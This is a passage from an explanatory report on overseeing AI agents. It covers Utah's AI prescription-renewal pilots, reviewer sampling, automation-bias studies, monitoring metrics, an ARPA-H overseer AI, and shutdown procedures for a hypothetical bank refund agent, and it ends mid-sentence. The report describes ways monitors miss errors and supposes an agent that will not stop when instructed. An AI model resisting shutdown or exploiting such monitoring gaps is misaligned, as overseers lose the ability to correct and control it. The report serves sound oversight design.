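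Physicians also disagree with one another, which limits what agreement can measure. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, which makes the 91% agreement rate look less worrying. But two systems can have the same agreement rate even if one differs from physicians over harmless paperwork and the other occasionally renews a drug that could kill. A gate needs a separate count of serious errors, with severity rated by someone who doesn't know whether the AI or a person made the decision.

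Doctronic's own physicians reviewed these results, and the company benefits when they agree with the agent. Stanford Law School's March summary criticized the lack of plans for independent evaluation or public reporting. The state has since published the results and started an independent review, which partly addresses the criticism, but the 91% and 97% figures still depend on the company's reviewers.

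Harm may also appear long after the review. A patient who should have stopped a drug might bleed two months later and go to a hospital where the staff have never heard of Doctronic. The agreement requires the company to report the harm it learns of, which is much less than the harm that occurs, so the state's statement that it had received no reports of serious incidents is mildly reassuring at best. Better evidence would come from following patients through hospital and pharmacy records and comparing them with similar patients who renewed their prescriptions the usual way.

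The evidence before launch had the same weakness and concerned a different task. Doctronic's proposal cited a study by company scientists of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Diagnosing a new sore throat has little in common with deciding whether someone should still take a drug prescribed a year ago. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. An offline test on past renewals, or a few weeks of shadow running, could have supplied some of that data without exposing any patient to the AI's decisions.

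### The case for the pilot

The pilot's defenders compare it with the care patients actually get. The Office's memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and says a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Someone whose blood-pressure prescription runs out in the meantime may go without the drug. The memorandum also cites estimates that link missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100–300 billion in avoidable spending. An AI that renews a prescription in minutes, at night and in the patient's language, could prevent some of that harm.

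Ordinary renewals are also less careful than critics sometimes imply. The memorandum describes covering clinicians who work through queues of requests with little individual review, and telehealth services that renew drugs without ever seeing the patient's records. Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill, typically of up to 30 days, from the pharmacy's own records. Requiring Doctronic to obtain a full medical record would set a standard that several existing channels don't meet. The Office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, and that it note the reason if they decline both.

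The argument is serious, but the memorandum acknowledges that a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency physician can examine the patient in person. It also concedes that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. The American College of Physicians adds that a doctor may notice a worsening condition when a patient requests a refill. Doctronic's patients must still see a clinician after a limited number of refills, so the pilot delays that contact but doesn't remove it.

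The access argument also depends on figures that nobody has yet. The 125,000 deaths cover medication missed for any reason, including cost and forgetfulness. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, and a refill service could remove only part of that. According to the status page, the Office had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. The memorandum also gives no error rate for ordinary renewals. If clinicians working through a queue make serious errors in 0.5% of renewals, an AI with a 0.2% rate would be an improvement, and requiring it to reach 0.1% would leave patients worse off. But if the clinicians' rate is 0.05%, the same AI would make serious errors four times as often. A review of past renewals could estimate the clinicians' rate without involving any AI.

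The pilot's risks are fairly low while physicians approve every renewal, and most of the access benefits are already available, although the company has to pay for the physicians' time. The case for starting the pilot was therefore stronger than the case for removing physician approval now. In July, the Associated Press reported that physicians were still reviewing every order and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

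### What a 10% sample catches

For rare errors, sampling is close to no review at all. Suppose the AI makes a serious error in 0.1% of renewals and physicians check a random 10%. The chance that a given renewal is both wrong and in the sample is one in 10,000. On average, the AI will have made ten serious errors by the time one appears in the sample. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one, the state would have to wait for about 30,000 renewals, with about 30 serious errors among them. At a 5% sampling rate, the lowest in Doctronic's agreement, these numbers of renewals and errors double. All these figures assume that the reviewer recognises the error.

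A random sample is much better at detecting a sudden rise in errors. If an update raised the error rate to 1%, an error would appear in the 10% sample about once every 1,000 renewals. Sampling can therefore reveal a large change, but it cannot confirm that an error is rare or protect the patients whose renewals nobody checks.

Reviewers can catch more serious errors by concentrating on high-risk cases. Suppose that blood thinners make up 5% of renewals but account for half of the serious errors. Physicians who can review 10% of all renewals could check every blood thinner renewal and a random 5.3% of the others. They would then see about 53% of the serious errors, compared with 10% if they reviewed the same number of renewals at random. The random sample still matters because it may reveal dangers that nobody predicted.

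The firm should also decide in advance how many sampled errors will bring back full human approval. Suppose the refund bank tolerates minor errors in 0.1% of payments and its clerks check 1,000 payments a month. At that rate, they would find about one error in an average month and four or more in only about 2% of months, so four is a sensible trigger for restoring full approval. A single serious error should also be enough to restore it.

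### The newer pilots

Utah's later agreements set firmer requirements than its agreement with Doctronic. Under one of them, Legion Health renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 requests, which they review before renewal, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both have fallen short.

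In October 2026 Utah added three pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The new pilots could eventually provide medication and care plans without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). The Office also signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and others to test tools and report back (KPCW, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026). The expansion includes outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026).

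The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic's because the AI assesses the patient and chooses a treatment that no physician has previously prescribed. The state has compensated with a narrower task and stricter review. The AI may prescribe only low-risk creams and gels, and rules block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or severely affected. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the gates:

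- Two independent physicians approve every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy.
- The company may apply to move to weekly review after the fact once agreement reaches at least 95% and the system has missed no hard stops in hundreds of cases.
- In the long term, physicians check at least 10% of cases each month, plus every reported harm or clinical disagreement.
- The company must report a severe adverse event, critical failure or data breach within 24 hours, and the system returns to full physician review at once.

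Counting missed hard stops separately is an improvement, because a high agreement rate can no longer outweigh a prescription to a pregnant patient. The rule for returning to full review is much clearer than in Doctronic's original agreement, which lets the state demand a plan or end the pilot but does not specify what would trigger that return. "Hundreds of cases" is still too few to rule out rare harms. Even 500 cases without harm would leave an upper bound of about 0.6% on the rate of harm, which may be tolerable for acne cream but would not be for a blood thinner.

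Doctronic's agreement had an initial term of 12 months, to October 2026. The Office treats any continuation as a new decision, and could use it to add the numerical thresholds and the automatic return to full review that the later pilots have.

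## Making human review catch errors

After a serious failure, Utah's acne pilot returns to full physician review, and the refund bank would have its clerks review every claim again. Both plans rely on reviewers noticing an agent's errors. In experiments, doctors and other professionals often miss such errors, and how many they catch depends heavily on what they see and how their employer organises the work.

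### What an approval requires

A clerk's approval is a useful check only if the clerk could find the agent's mistake and would then refuse. The clerk therefore needs the time and competence to judge the claim, information that the agent did not select, and the authority to refuse without penalty.

Firms can easily overlook what information a reviewer gets. A clerk who sees only what the agent gathered can share its mistake, as Utah's physicians can. If the agent never searched for earlier refunds, for example, the clerk may approve a claim the bank has already paid. The clerk's screen should also show the customer's own message and an account history that ordinary software retrieves. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but contextual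 information did.

Penalties for refusing can be small and unintended. If approval takes one click and refusal requires a written justification, a clerk with an hourly target loses time on every refusal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Targets can have a similar effect on experienced staff. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a Chinese small-business lender whose loan officers make the final decision after an AI model makes a recommendation. Officers added less profit when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues.

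Formal authority to override an AI may not be enough either. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, held interviews and workshops with 13 human resources and banking professionals. The professionals saw themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. A bank that wants its clerks to refuse bad payments should therefore write down the grounds for refusing.

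### The load on the refund team

Suppose the refund agent decides 2,000 claims a day and a clerk spends three minutes reviewing each. Review takes 100 hours a day, or about 15 people working seven productive hours each, not counting cover for holidays or sickness. If 2% of the agent's decisions are wrong and clerks catch 70% of those, they correct 28 errors a day and miss 12, which works out to more than three and a half hours of review time per correction.

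Clerks will also overturn some correct decisions. If they overturn just 1% of the 1,960 correct ones, they add about 20 errors. The bank then makes 32 wrong decisions a day instead of 40, so 15 full-time reviewers reduce errors by only a fifth.

Spending one minute per claim would cut the team to five, but the clerks would presumably catch fewer errors. A better agent does not necessarily solve the problem. If only 0.2% of decisions were wrong, each of the 15 clerks would see an error about once every four working days, with more than 500 correct decisions in between. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua built a formal model in which people have less reason to stay attentive as an AI improves, so a better AI and its reviewer can together produce worse results. In the refund team, if the agent's error rate halved to 1% while the clerks' detection rate fell from 70% to 40%, 12 errors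 would still get through each day.

### Over-reliance and lost skill

Lisanne Bainbridge described both problems in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). She argued that the more an automated system does, the more its operator's skill and awareness decline, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi extend the argument to AI agents and conclude that overseeing them weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

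Much of the vocabulary of over-reliance comes from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who in 1997 called excessive reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". Researchers now usually call one form of misuse "automation bias", the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite contradictory information.

A clerk can start to rely too much on the agent on the first day, while deskilling takes months. A clerk who has approved the agent's decisions for a year may have forgotten how to tell a hotel's temporary hold from a settled charge, and a new clerk may never have learned. Reminding them to be careful will not teach them the difference.

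Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a supplier trains the agent using clerks' approvals as signs of success, hasty approvals will reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which encourage hastier approvals. They present this as a risk to investigate and do not demonstrate it in a deployed system.

### How often reviewers miss errors

General training in AI does not reliably prevent over-reliance on it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored an average of 73.3% on diagnostic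 reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 76% of cases, compared with 91% for the other group.

About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The averages therefore include physicians who did not look at the advice, and they appear to include the cases where the advice was sound, so the effect of reading a wrong recommendation was probably larger than 14 points.

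Showing reviewers how far to trust each recommendation can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light, which the researchers derived from three models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be slight. The researchers tested the cues together, so it is unclear which one worked. A green light could also make reviewers more likely to accept an error if all the models share it.

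These physicians checked a recommendation, but someone overseeing an agent may have to check a long series of actions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 participants, of how people oversee an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and guessed it, and only three participants noticed.

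The second study compared three ways to summarise the agent's work. Participants recognised wrong answers in 9 of 23 trials (39%) with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 12 of 23 (52%) with a text that linked to evidence, and 15 of 23 (65%) with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This ranking is tentative because there were so few trials and each display came with different tasks. Many participants who accepted a wrong answer said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

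For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the checklist. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. A firm that judged the interface by speed or reviewers' confidence would have adopted it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents (2026)* cites a similar result from 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. They were confident while missing silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

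Explanations have worked better in lending. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. They did not override it much more often than other evaluators, but they chose better cases to override because they could spot contradictory rationales. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with the algorithm too often. The explanations gave evaluators something specific to check against the application, whereas a tidy account of an agent's steps mostly leads the reviewer to follow the same reasoning. For the refund clerk, "no earlier refund found" is therefore more useful with the search results beside it.

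### How far the findings carry over

Experience reduces over-reliance but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

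Other evidence suggests that laboratory studies exaggerate the problem. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four studies without it all had experts doing tasks that matched their work, while many of the nine used paid online participants with little stake in the result. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised field experiment on college admissions, in which arbitrary changes in an algorithm's predictions had little effect on experts' decisions.

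Reviewers can also rely too little on an AI's advice. In a 2023 experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants, some with advice from an AI. When the AI clearly preferred one applicant, those with advice chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by following the advice. They were also just as likely to follow an AI that used gender and nationality as one that did not, even though the researchers had told them which kind they had. Making reviewers more sceptical or more trusting would not fix this, because their reliance did not depend on the quality of the advice.

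None of these studies tested clerks who review thousands of small refunds. The physician trials had errors in half the recommendations, and the mammogram study had them in 30% of its test cases, so participants had far more chances to become suspicious than a clerk who sees an error in one claim out of 50. But a clerk knows the work and is accountable for the result. The 70% detection rate in the refund example is therefore a guess, and probably too high if the clerk sees only the agent's own summary, so the bank has to measure its own rate.

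### Remedies and the evidence for them

The bank can review fewer claims and spend longer on each. If it sends clerks only the 400 claims with the most at stake, the same 15 people have 15 minutes for each one. *Oversight Has a Capacity (2026)* treats reviewers' attention as limited and finds that escalating only some cases is safer than escalating all of them, because each extra request tires the reviewer and makes careless approval more likely. The safest escalation rate depends on the reviewers and the work.

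A firm can select cases for human review by how serious an error would be or by how likely the agent is to be wrong. Selecting by likelihood of error depends on how well software recognises doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. For a firm handling 2,000 refund claims a day, the first system would require 192 more reviews a day than the second.

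Reviewing only selected cases also leaves errors in the cases that nobody sees. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI (2026)* simulated reviews of US food assistance payments. Even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target error rate, compared with 27 when ordinary review also continued. The refund bank should likewise keep a random sample of low-stakes claims in human review, at a rate set by the calculations used for Utah's pilot.

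Another remedy is to have clerks record a decision before they see the agent's. This prevents anchoring, in which an answer someone has already seen pulls their own judgement towards it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings (2026)* cites research in which wrong computer prompts made readers of medical images miss cancers they had identified correctly without help. Recording the first decision also lets the bank measure over-reliance, because the record shows when a clerk correctly refuses a claim and then switches to match the agent. *Stuck on Suggestions (2026)* similarly counts the cases in which pathologists working with AI abandon an initially correct judgement for wrong advice.

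The drawback is that the clerk does the whole job again. If an unaided decision takes eight minutes, applying the rule to all 2,000 claims would need about 38 people, and the agent would save no labour. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may also dislike the extra work. The method therefore suits a small number of serious cases, plus a sample to check whether clerks still think for themselves.

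Seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among the real cases, measure how well reviewers catch errors, though they do not improve any individual review. The refund bank could add ten a day, which would take half an hour of clerks' time, and use software to cancel any of these payments that a clerk approves. After 20 working days it would have 200 results. If clerks caught 140, their detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 76%. The bank could then estimate how many real errors clerks miss. If they find 28 a day at a 70% detection rate, there are probably about 40 a day, of which they miss 12.

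That estimate holds only if the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. An obvious one, such as an £84,000 refund, would make reviewers look better than they are. The bank should copy errors that customers or auditors found later, and include wrongful refusals. Each clerk would see only about 13 seeded cases a month, too few to judge one person fairly. Mitchell and colleagues recommend responding to missed seeded errors with a break, a change of task or retraining, but warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to score well on the measure without reviewing better. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* pairs the detection rate with the time spent per case and the age of the approval queue, and suggests pausing low-priority agents when reviewers reach their limit. The bank can also slow the agent down if, for example, detection falls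 to 50% on busy afternoons.

Rotation has the least support, and the evidence for it is indirect. At the lender that Chen and colleagues studied, loan officers added less value at peak hours and on working days around national holidays, which the researchers used as signs of mental fatigue. That suggests limiting long or crowded shifts, but doesn't show that moving people between tasks would restore their attention. Rotation is easier to justify as a way to keep clerks from losing their skills, if they spend part of the week deciding claims without the agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends reserving some decisions for people so that they keep the skills to oversee the rest. The claims that clerks decide without the agent could also serve as the cases on which they decide first, so the bank would pay for the unaided work only once.

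### Whether a person should approve every action

One view is that firms should replace human approval of each action with limits and monitoring, because approval cannot scale. The refund figures support this view. Every additional 2,000 claims a day would need another 15 clerks, who would still miss errors, whereas a payment cap applies equally strictly to every claim. Nominal approval can also be worse than none if managers relax other controls because they believe a person checks everything.

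American examiners can accept this view. The OCC's framework suggests that banks may adjust human involvement based on how consequential, autonomous and reversible a use of AI is, and how many cases it handles, according to Morrison Foerster. Volume is an ambiguous guide because a large number of cases makes it less practical to approve each one but also multiplies the harm from a repeated error. Thailand's central bank is more prescriptive. Kang reports that its 2025 policy requires human participation or oversight when AI is used to approve credit, new accounts, withdrawals or transfers.

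The opposing view is that removing approval deprives people of a decision-maker they can persuade. Suppose a hotel closed after a flood and moved a customer to its sister property, so her two charges have different booking references. The agent treats them as two separate stays and refuses her claim. A cap does not help her, and a monitor will probably classify the refusal as ordinary. She needs someone who can listen to an explanation that the policy does not cover and change the decision.

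The Chinese lender fully automated its loan decisions in 2021, then brought loan officers back in mid-2023 because of a cap on interest rates and stronger competition. An officer now meets each applicant online for about 30 minutes before deciding. Chen and colleagues found that the officers' decisions earned more on average than the AI's recommendations would have. Officers contributed more when they used information that is hard to put in a database, such as the story behind a lawsuit or an odd cash flow. The study measures the company's profit on approved loans, so it does not show whether rejected applicants got a fairer hearing.

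Customers may value a person's involvement too. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with a large European savings bank. Giving a banker the final say over AI investment advice did not lower its quality, and customers followed it more often than advice from the AI alone, which left them better off. That trust would be misplaced if the banker approved everything without reading it.

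Reviewers who are free to use their judgment may use it for bad reasons as well as good ones. The Chinese officers added less value when they came from the same hometown as the borrower, and the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment overrode a fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. Firms therefore need to have reviewers record their reasons, and later check for patterns in who benefits from their decisions.

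A three-minute approval doesn't give the refund customer this kind of hearing anyway, because the clerk reads her file without speaking to her. Half an hour with every claimant would take 1,000 hours a day, or about 143 people. But if the agent refuses 10% of claims, half an hour with each of those 200 customers takes 100 hours, the same time the bank was spending on three-minute reviews of every claim. If only a quarter of them ask for a conversation, four people can handle the conversations.

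For small refunds, that is a better use of the staff. The clerks would no longer correct wrong payments, worth at most about £2,350 a day (28 × £84), so the bank would have to limit those losses through its caps and monitoring. It should still have clerks check some refusals that nobody contests, since the customers who most need help may be the least likely to ask. The same exchange would be a mistake for blood thinner renewals, because a conversation afterwards cannot reverse a haemorrhage. For these, the firm should still require approval before the agent acts, and limit the number of renewals the agent handles to what reviewers can examine properly.

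## Monitoring a running agent and stopping it

Once clerks stop approving every small refund, the bank itself must detect when the agent goes wrong and stop it before the losses grow. Many firms would struggle to do this. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) observe in *The Agentic Regulator* that traditional financial institutions often still depend on manual reviews at fixed intervals. A quarterly review may suit a credit model that changes once a year, but an agent that makes 300 payments an hour can do a great deal of harm between reviews.

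### What to measure

The bank can count payments and refusals immediately. It learns about errors more slowly, from clerks who review a sample or from complaints that arrive weeks later. It needs both the counts and the error reports, and each can be misleading.

| Measure | What a change may reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in a reviewed sample | The agent decides badly | Samples are small, and reviewers miss errors |
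| Refusal rate | The agent has become too strict or too lenient | The rate stays level if the agent refuses the wrong people |
| Overrides by clerks | Clerks disagree with the agent more often | A fall can mean a better agent or tired clerks |
| Unusual sequences of actions | The agent pays without checking, or repeats a step | New but legitimate claims also look unusual |
| Results by customer group | One group bears most of the harm | Figures for small groups are noisy, and groups make different claims |

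Seeded errors help firms interpret a fall in overrides. If clerks override the agent less often but still catch the seeded errors, the agent has probably improved. If they also catch fewer seeded errors, they have probably stopped checking its work.

In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero of the Spanish bank Santander also suggest watching for agents that repeatedly approach a limit without crossing it. For the refund agent, a sudden rise in £99 claims would be a warning that fraudsters have learned about the £100 limit.

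Each measure needs a threshold. Suppose the agent decides 2,000 claims a day and normally refuses 10% of them. Chance alone moves the daily count around its average of 200, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the variation) of

*√(2,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 13*

A limit two standard deviations above the average, at 227 refusals, would raise a false alarm on about one day in 44. A bank that watched 20 unrelated measures this way would get a false alarm roughly every other day, and its staff would learn to ignore them. A limit of 240 makes false alarms rare but misses slow faults. If the refusal rate crept up to 11%, the daily count would pass 240 on fewer than one day in ten. A running total is better at detecting such a rise, because ten days at 11% produce 200 extra refusals, when chance would typically account for about 42.

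This arithmetic treats claims as independent, but real claims arrive in clusters, as when a hotel chain's faulty card terminal charges hundreds of guests twice. The bank should therefore use its own records, including those from shadow running, to set wider limits.

An overall average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose 100 of the day's claims come from customers who write in Polish, and a fault makes the agent refuse 20% of those instead of 10%. Total refusals rise from 200 to 210, which looks ordinary. If the bank counts the Polish claims separately, 20 refusals is more than three standard deviations above the expected ten, and the alarm goes off on the first day. Staff then have to read the cases, since the difference may have an innocent cause.

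Grouping does not help with a single catastrophic event. If the agent sends one customer's card history to a stranger and handles the other 1,999 claims perfectly, its error rate that day is 0.05%. The bank therefore needs a list of events that trigger action the first time they happen.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose a broader measure, which compares the whole mix of actions with the mix the firm expects:

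*M₂ = 1 − D(observed, expected) / log 2*

Here *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. *M₂* is 1 when the two mixes match and 0 when they have nothing in common. The researchers tested *M₂* in a simulation with eight types of action, one of them forbidden. In the faulty runs, the mix of permitted actions changed for 70 steps before the forbidden action became common. *M₂* gave warning a median of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only forbidden actions.

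The researchers built that early change into the simulation, so the result does not show how often real faults produce one. They also acknowledge that *M₂* can miss harm that leaves the mix unchanged. For example, an agent would score perfectly if it still refused 10% of claims but chose the wrong ones to refuse.

### A second AI as overseer

Staff cannot read every case behind these figures, but a supervisory agent, an AI system that checks another agent's outputs or actions, might. The US government's health research agency, ARPA-H, is funding one. The programme's web page, *ADVOCATE*, describes a clinical agent that could adjust a heart patient's appointments, medication, diet and exercise on its own, and a separate "overseer" that would monitor such agents once clinics use them.

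The programme runs for four years and has a budget of $62.7 million. ARPA-H chose three teams to build the clinical agent, which will look after people with heart failure between visits and call in the human care team when necessary. Atman Health is combining a voice interface with a clinical decision engine, and Tempus AI is extending its patient app. Updoc separates conversation from clinical authority, so a rules system built by clinicians checks every action the AI proposes before it takes effect. The teams must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of receiving their contracts. Duke University will test the agents across five health systems, and Kaiser Permanente plans shadow running and randomised trials.

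Stanford University is building the overseer, which has three stages that use progressively more computing power: an outlier filter, a rule check and an auditing agent that gives a reason for each finding. If the clinical agent proposed doubling a patient's diuretic dose, the filter might flag the unusual increase, and a rule might require a recent potassium test. The auditor might then search the patient's record for signs of kidney disease and explain why the new dose is unsafe.

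Running the cheap stages first saves money, but if only flagged cases move on, later stages cannot catch unsafe recommendations that an earlier stage missed. If each stage catches 90% of the unsafe recommendations that reach it, the three together catch only 73%. An outlier filter will also miss a mistake that the clinical agent makes with every patient, because none of those recommendations will look unusual.

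The main weakness of this approach is that both systems may make the same errors. If the clinical agent makes ten serious errors in 10,000 recommendations, an overseer that catches 90% of them lets one through. But if four of the ten happen because a kidney test is missing from the patient's record, an overseer reading the same record will probably miss all four, and between four and five errors will get through on average. The two systems can also make the same errors because they run on the same model or were trained on similar data. Kurshan and colleagues recommend varied components for robustness, and warn that finance depends heavily on a few suppliers' models, which exposes both firms' and regulators' models to attack.

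The overseer is more independent if it also gets information from its own sources, such as hospital admission or pharmacy records. Using a different model would not supply the missing kidney test. Fixed rules, like those in Stanford's and Updoc's designs, do not share a language model's errors, though the people who write them can make mistakes.

ARPA-H's announcement describes the design but gives no detection rates. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the programme independently. The most useful figure it could publish is the share of the clinical agent's errors that the overseer caught. Those errors should be identified from what later happened to patients, because the overseer's alerts don't include the errors it missed.

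Too many false alarms may also lead clinicians to dismiss a real one. If the overseer caught nine of the ten errors but also flagged 1% of the sound recommendations, clinicians would get about 109 alerts, of which nine would be real.

### Stopping the refund agent

An alarm is useful only if it leads to the agent being stopped, and the time this takes is one of the three factors in the loss formula. Suppose the card network changes the format of its replies at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, and the hypothetical refund agent starts refusing one valid claim after another because it mistakes settled charges for temporary holds.

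The bank has decided in advance what each alarm triggers, so nobody has to debate it when the number of refusals passes its limit at 3 a.m. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues suggest escalating from closer monitoring to reduced authority, isolation from live systems and finally shutdown. For the refusals alarm, software could immediately hold all refusals for a clerk, which would delay customers by a few hours if the alarm is false. A payment to a stranger's card would justify stopping the agent completely. Automatic shutdown is riskier for an agent like ADVOCATE's, because a patient halfway through a change of dose still needs someone to manage the change.

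The duty manager looks at a few refusals, sees the pattern and stops the agent. She should not need permission from the head of refunds, whose targets are harder to meet while the agent is off. Restarting the agent should be harder than stopping it, and the second line should first see evidence that the fault is gone.

The model may not stop when instructed, so the duty manager disables the agent's identity to prevent it from getting new access tokens. If the payment software does not check whether the bank has revoked a token, an existing ten-minute token will keep working until it expires. The duty manager also has to cancel scheduled jobs and any authority the agent has passed to other agents. The bank should rehearse this procedure regularly, because one that worked at launch may not cover tools added later.

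**Unfinished transactions.** Some claims are now half done. The agent may have paid one customer without recording it and promised another a refund that it never sent. If a clerk restarts these claims, some customers will be paid twice. The payment software can prevent that by giving each claim a single reference and rejecting a second payment under it. Clerks should check any payments still waiting for release, since cancelling them all would also hold up the valid ones.

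**Manual fallback.** If a clerk needs eight minutes to decide a claim without the agent, 15 clerks can handle about 790 a day, and the backlog grows by about 1,200. They should start with unauthorised payments, which have a legal deadline, and with customers in hardship. For a day or two, the bank could pay the smallest claims without reviewing them. If it paid all 1,200, at an average of £84, and 10% were invalid, it would lose about £10,000 a day, which may be cheaper than the delay. It could not do this for long, because fraudsters would notice. A bank that has dismissed its clerks has far fewer options. *Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that American and European regulators are examining how well banks can recover from serious disruptions.

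To repair the damage, the bank uses its logs to find every claim the agent decided after the fault began at 2 a.m., not just those it decided after the alarm. Clerks then reconsider the refused claims, including those from customers who never complained. A customer whose valid claim the agent refused should get her £84 and a refund of any overdraft fee the refusal caused.

**Notice to the authority.** Reporting duties depend on the kind of harm. Under Article 33 of the UK GDPR, a firm must report a personal data breach to the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. Weekends count, so if the bank discovered a breach at 3 a.m. on Sunday, its report would be due by 3 a.m. on Wednesday. If the bank does not yet have all the details, it can supply them in stages. This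 duty would apply if the agent had sent one customer's card history to another, but wrongly refusing refunds is not in itself a data breach. A separate FCA rule requires a firm to notify the FCA immediately of problems that could affect its services and cause customers serious detriment.

### When the supplier changes the model

The bank can best protect itself against sudden updates with a contract that lets it stay on a fixed version and requires the supplier to give notice of a new one and keep both available for a time. Before switching, the bank can run the new version on its offline test claims and in shadow mode, where it processes live claims but its outputs aren't used.

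The firm should compare the two versions claim by claim, because total scores can hide large changes. Suppose each version gets 40 of 2,000 test claims wrong. Both score 98%, but if they get different claims wrong, switching will change the outcome of 80 claims. The new errors may also be worse than the old ones, for example if they all affect customers who report fraud.

Some changes come without notice, and the bank can look for them by running the same 200 test claims through the agent every night. If an update alters 1% of decisions, the test has about an 87% chance of including at least one affected claim. If it alters 0.1%, the chance falls to about 18%. The bank also needs to know how often the agent's answers vary from night to night without an update, or it will mistake ordinary variation for the effect of an update.

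After an update, the agent should go back to an earlier gate, as it would for any new model. Returning to the old version helps only temporarily, because suppliers eventually withdraw old models. If the overseer runs on the same supplier's model, one update can change both systems, and the overseer may then classify the agent's new mistakes as normal.

### When every agent passes its own check

Several agents can each follow their own rules and still break the law together. Suppose a claim passes through a fraud-screening agent, a disputes agent and the refund agent, and the bank gives each one eight working hours. Even if all three always meet their limits, a claim may take 24 working hours, or about three working days. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The agents' monitors show no fault because none of them times the whole claim.

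De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated a failure of this kind in lending. They had 200 automated components assess applicants from two groups who were equally creditworthy. One group had thin credit files, so estimates of their creditworthiness were less certain. Each component reduced an applicant's score to allow for this:

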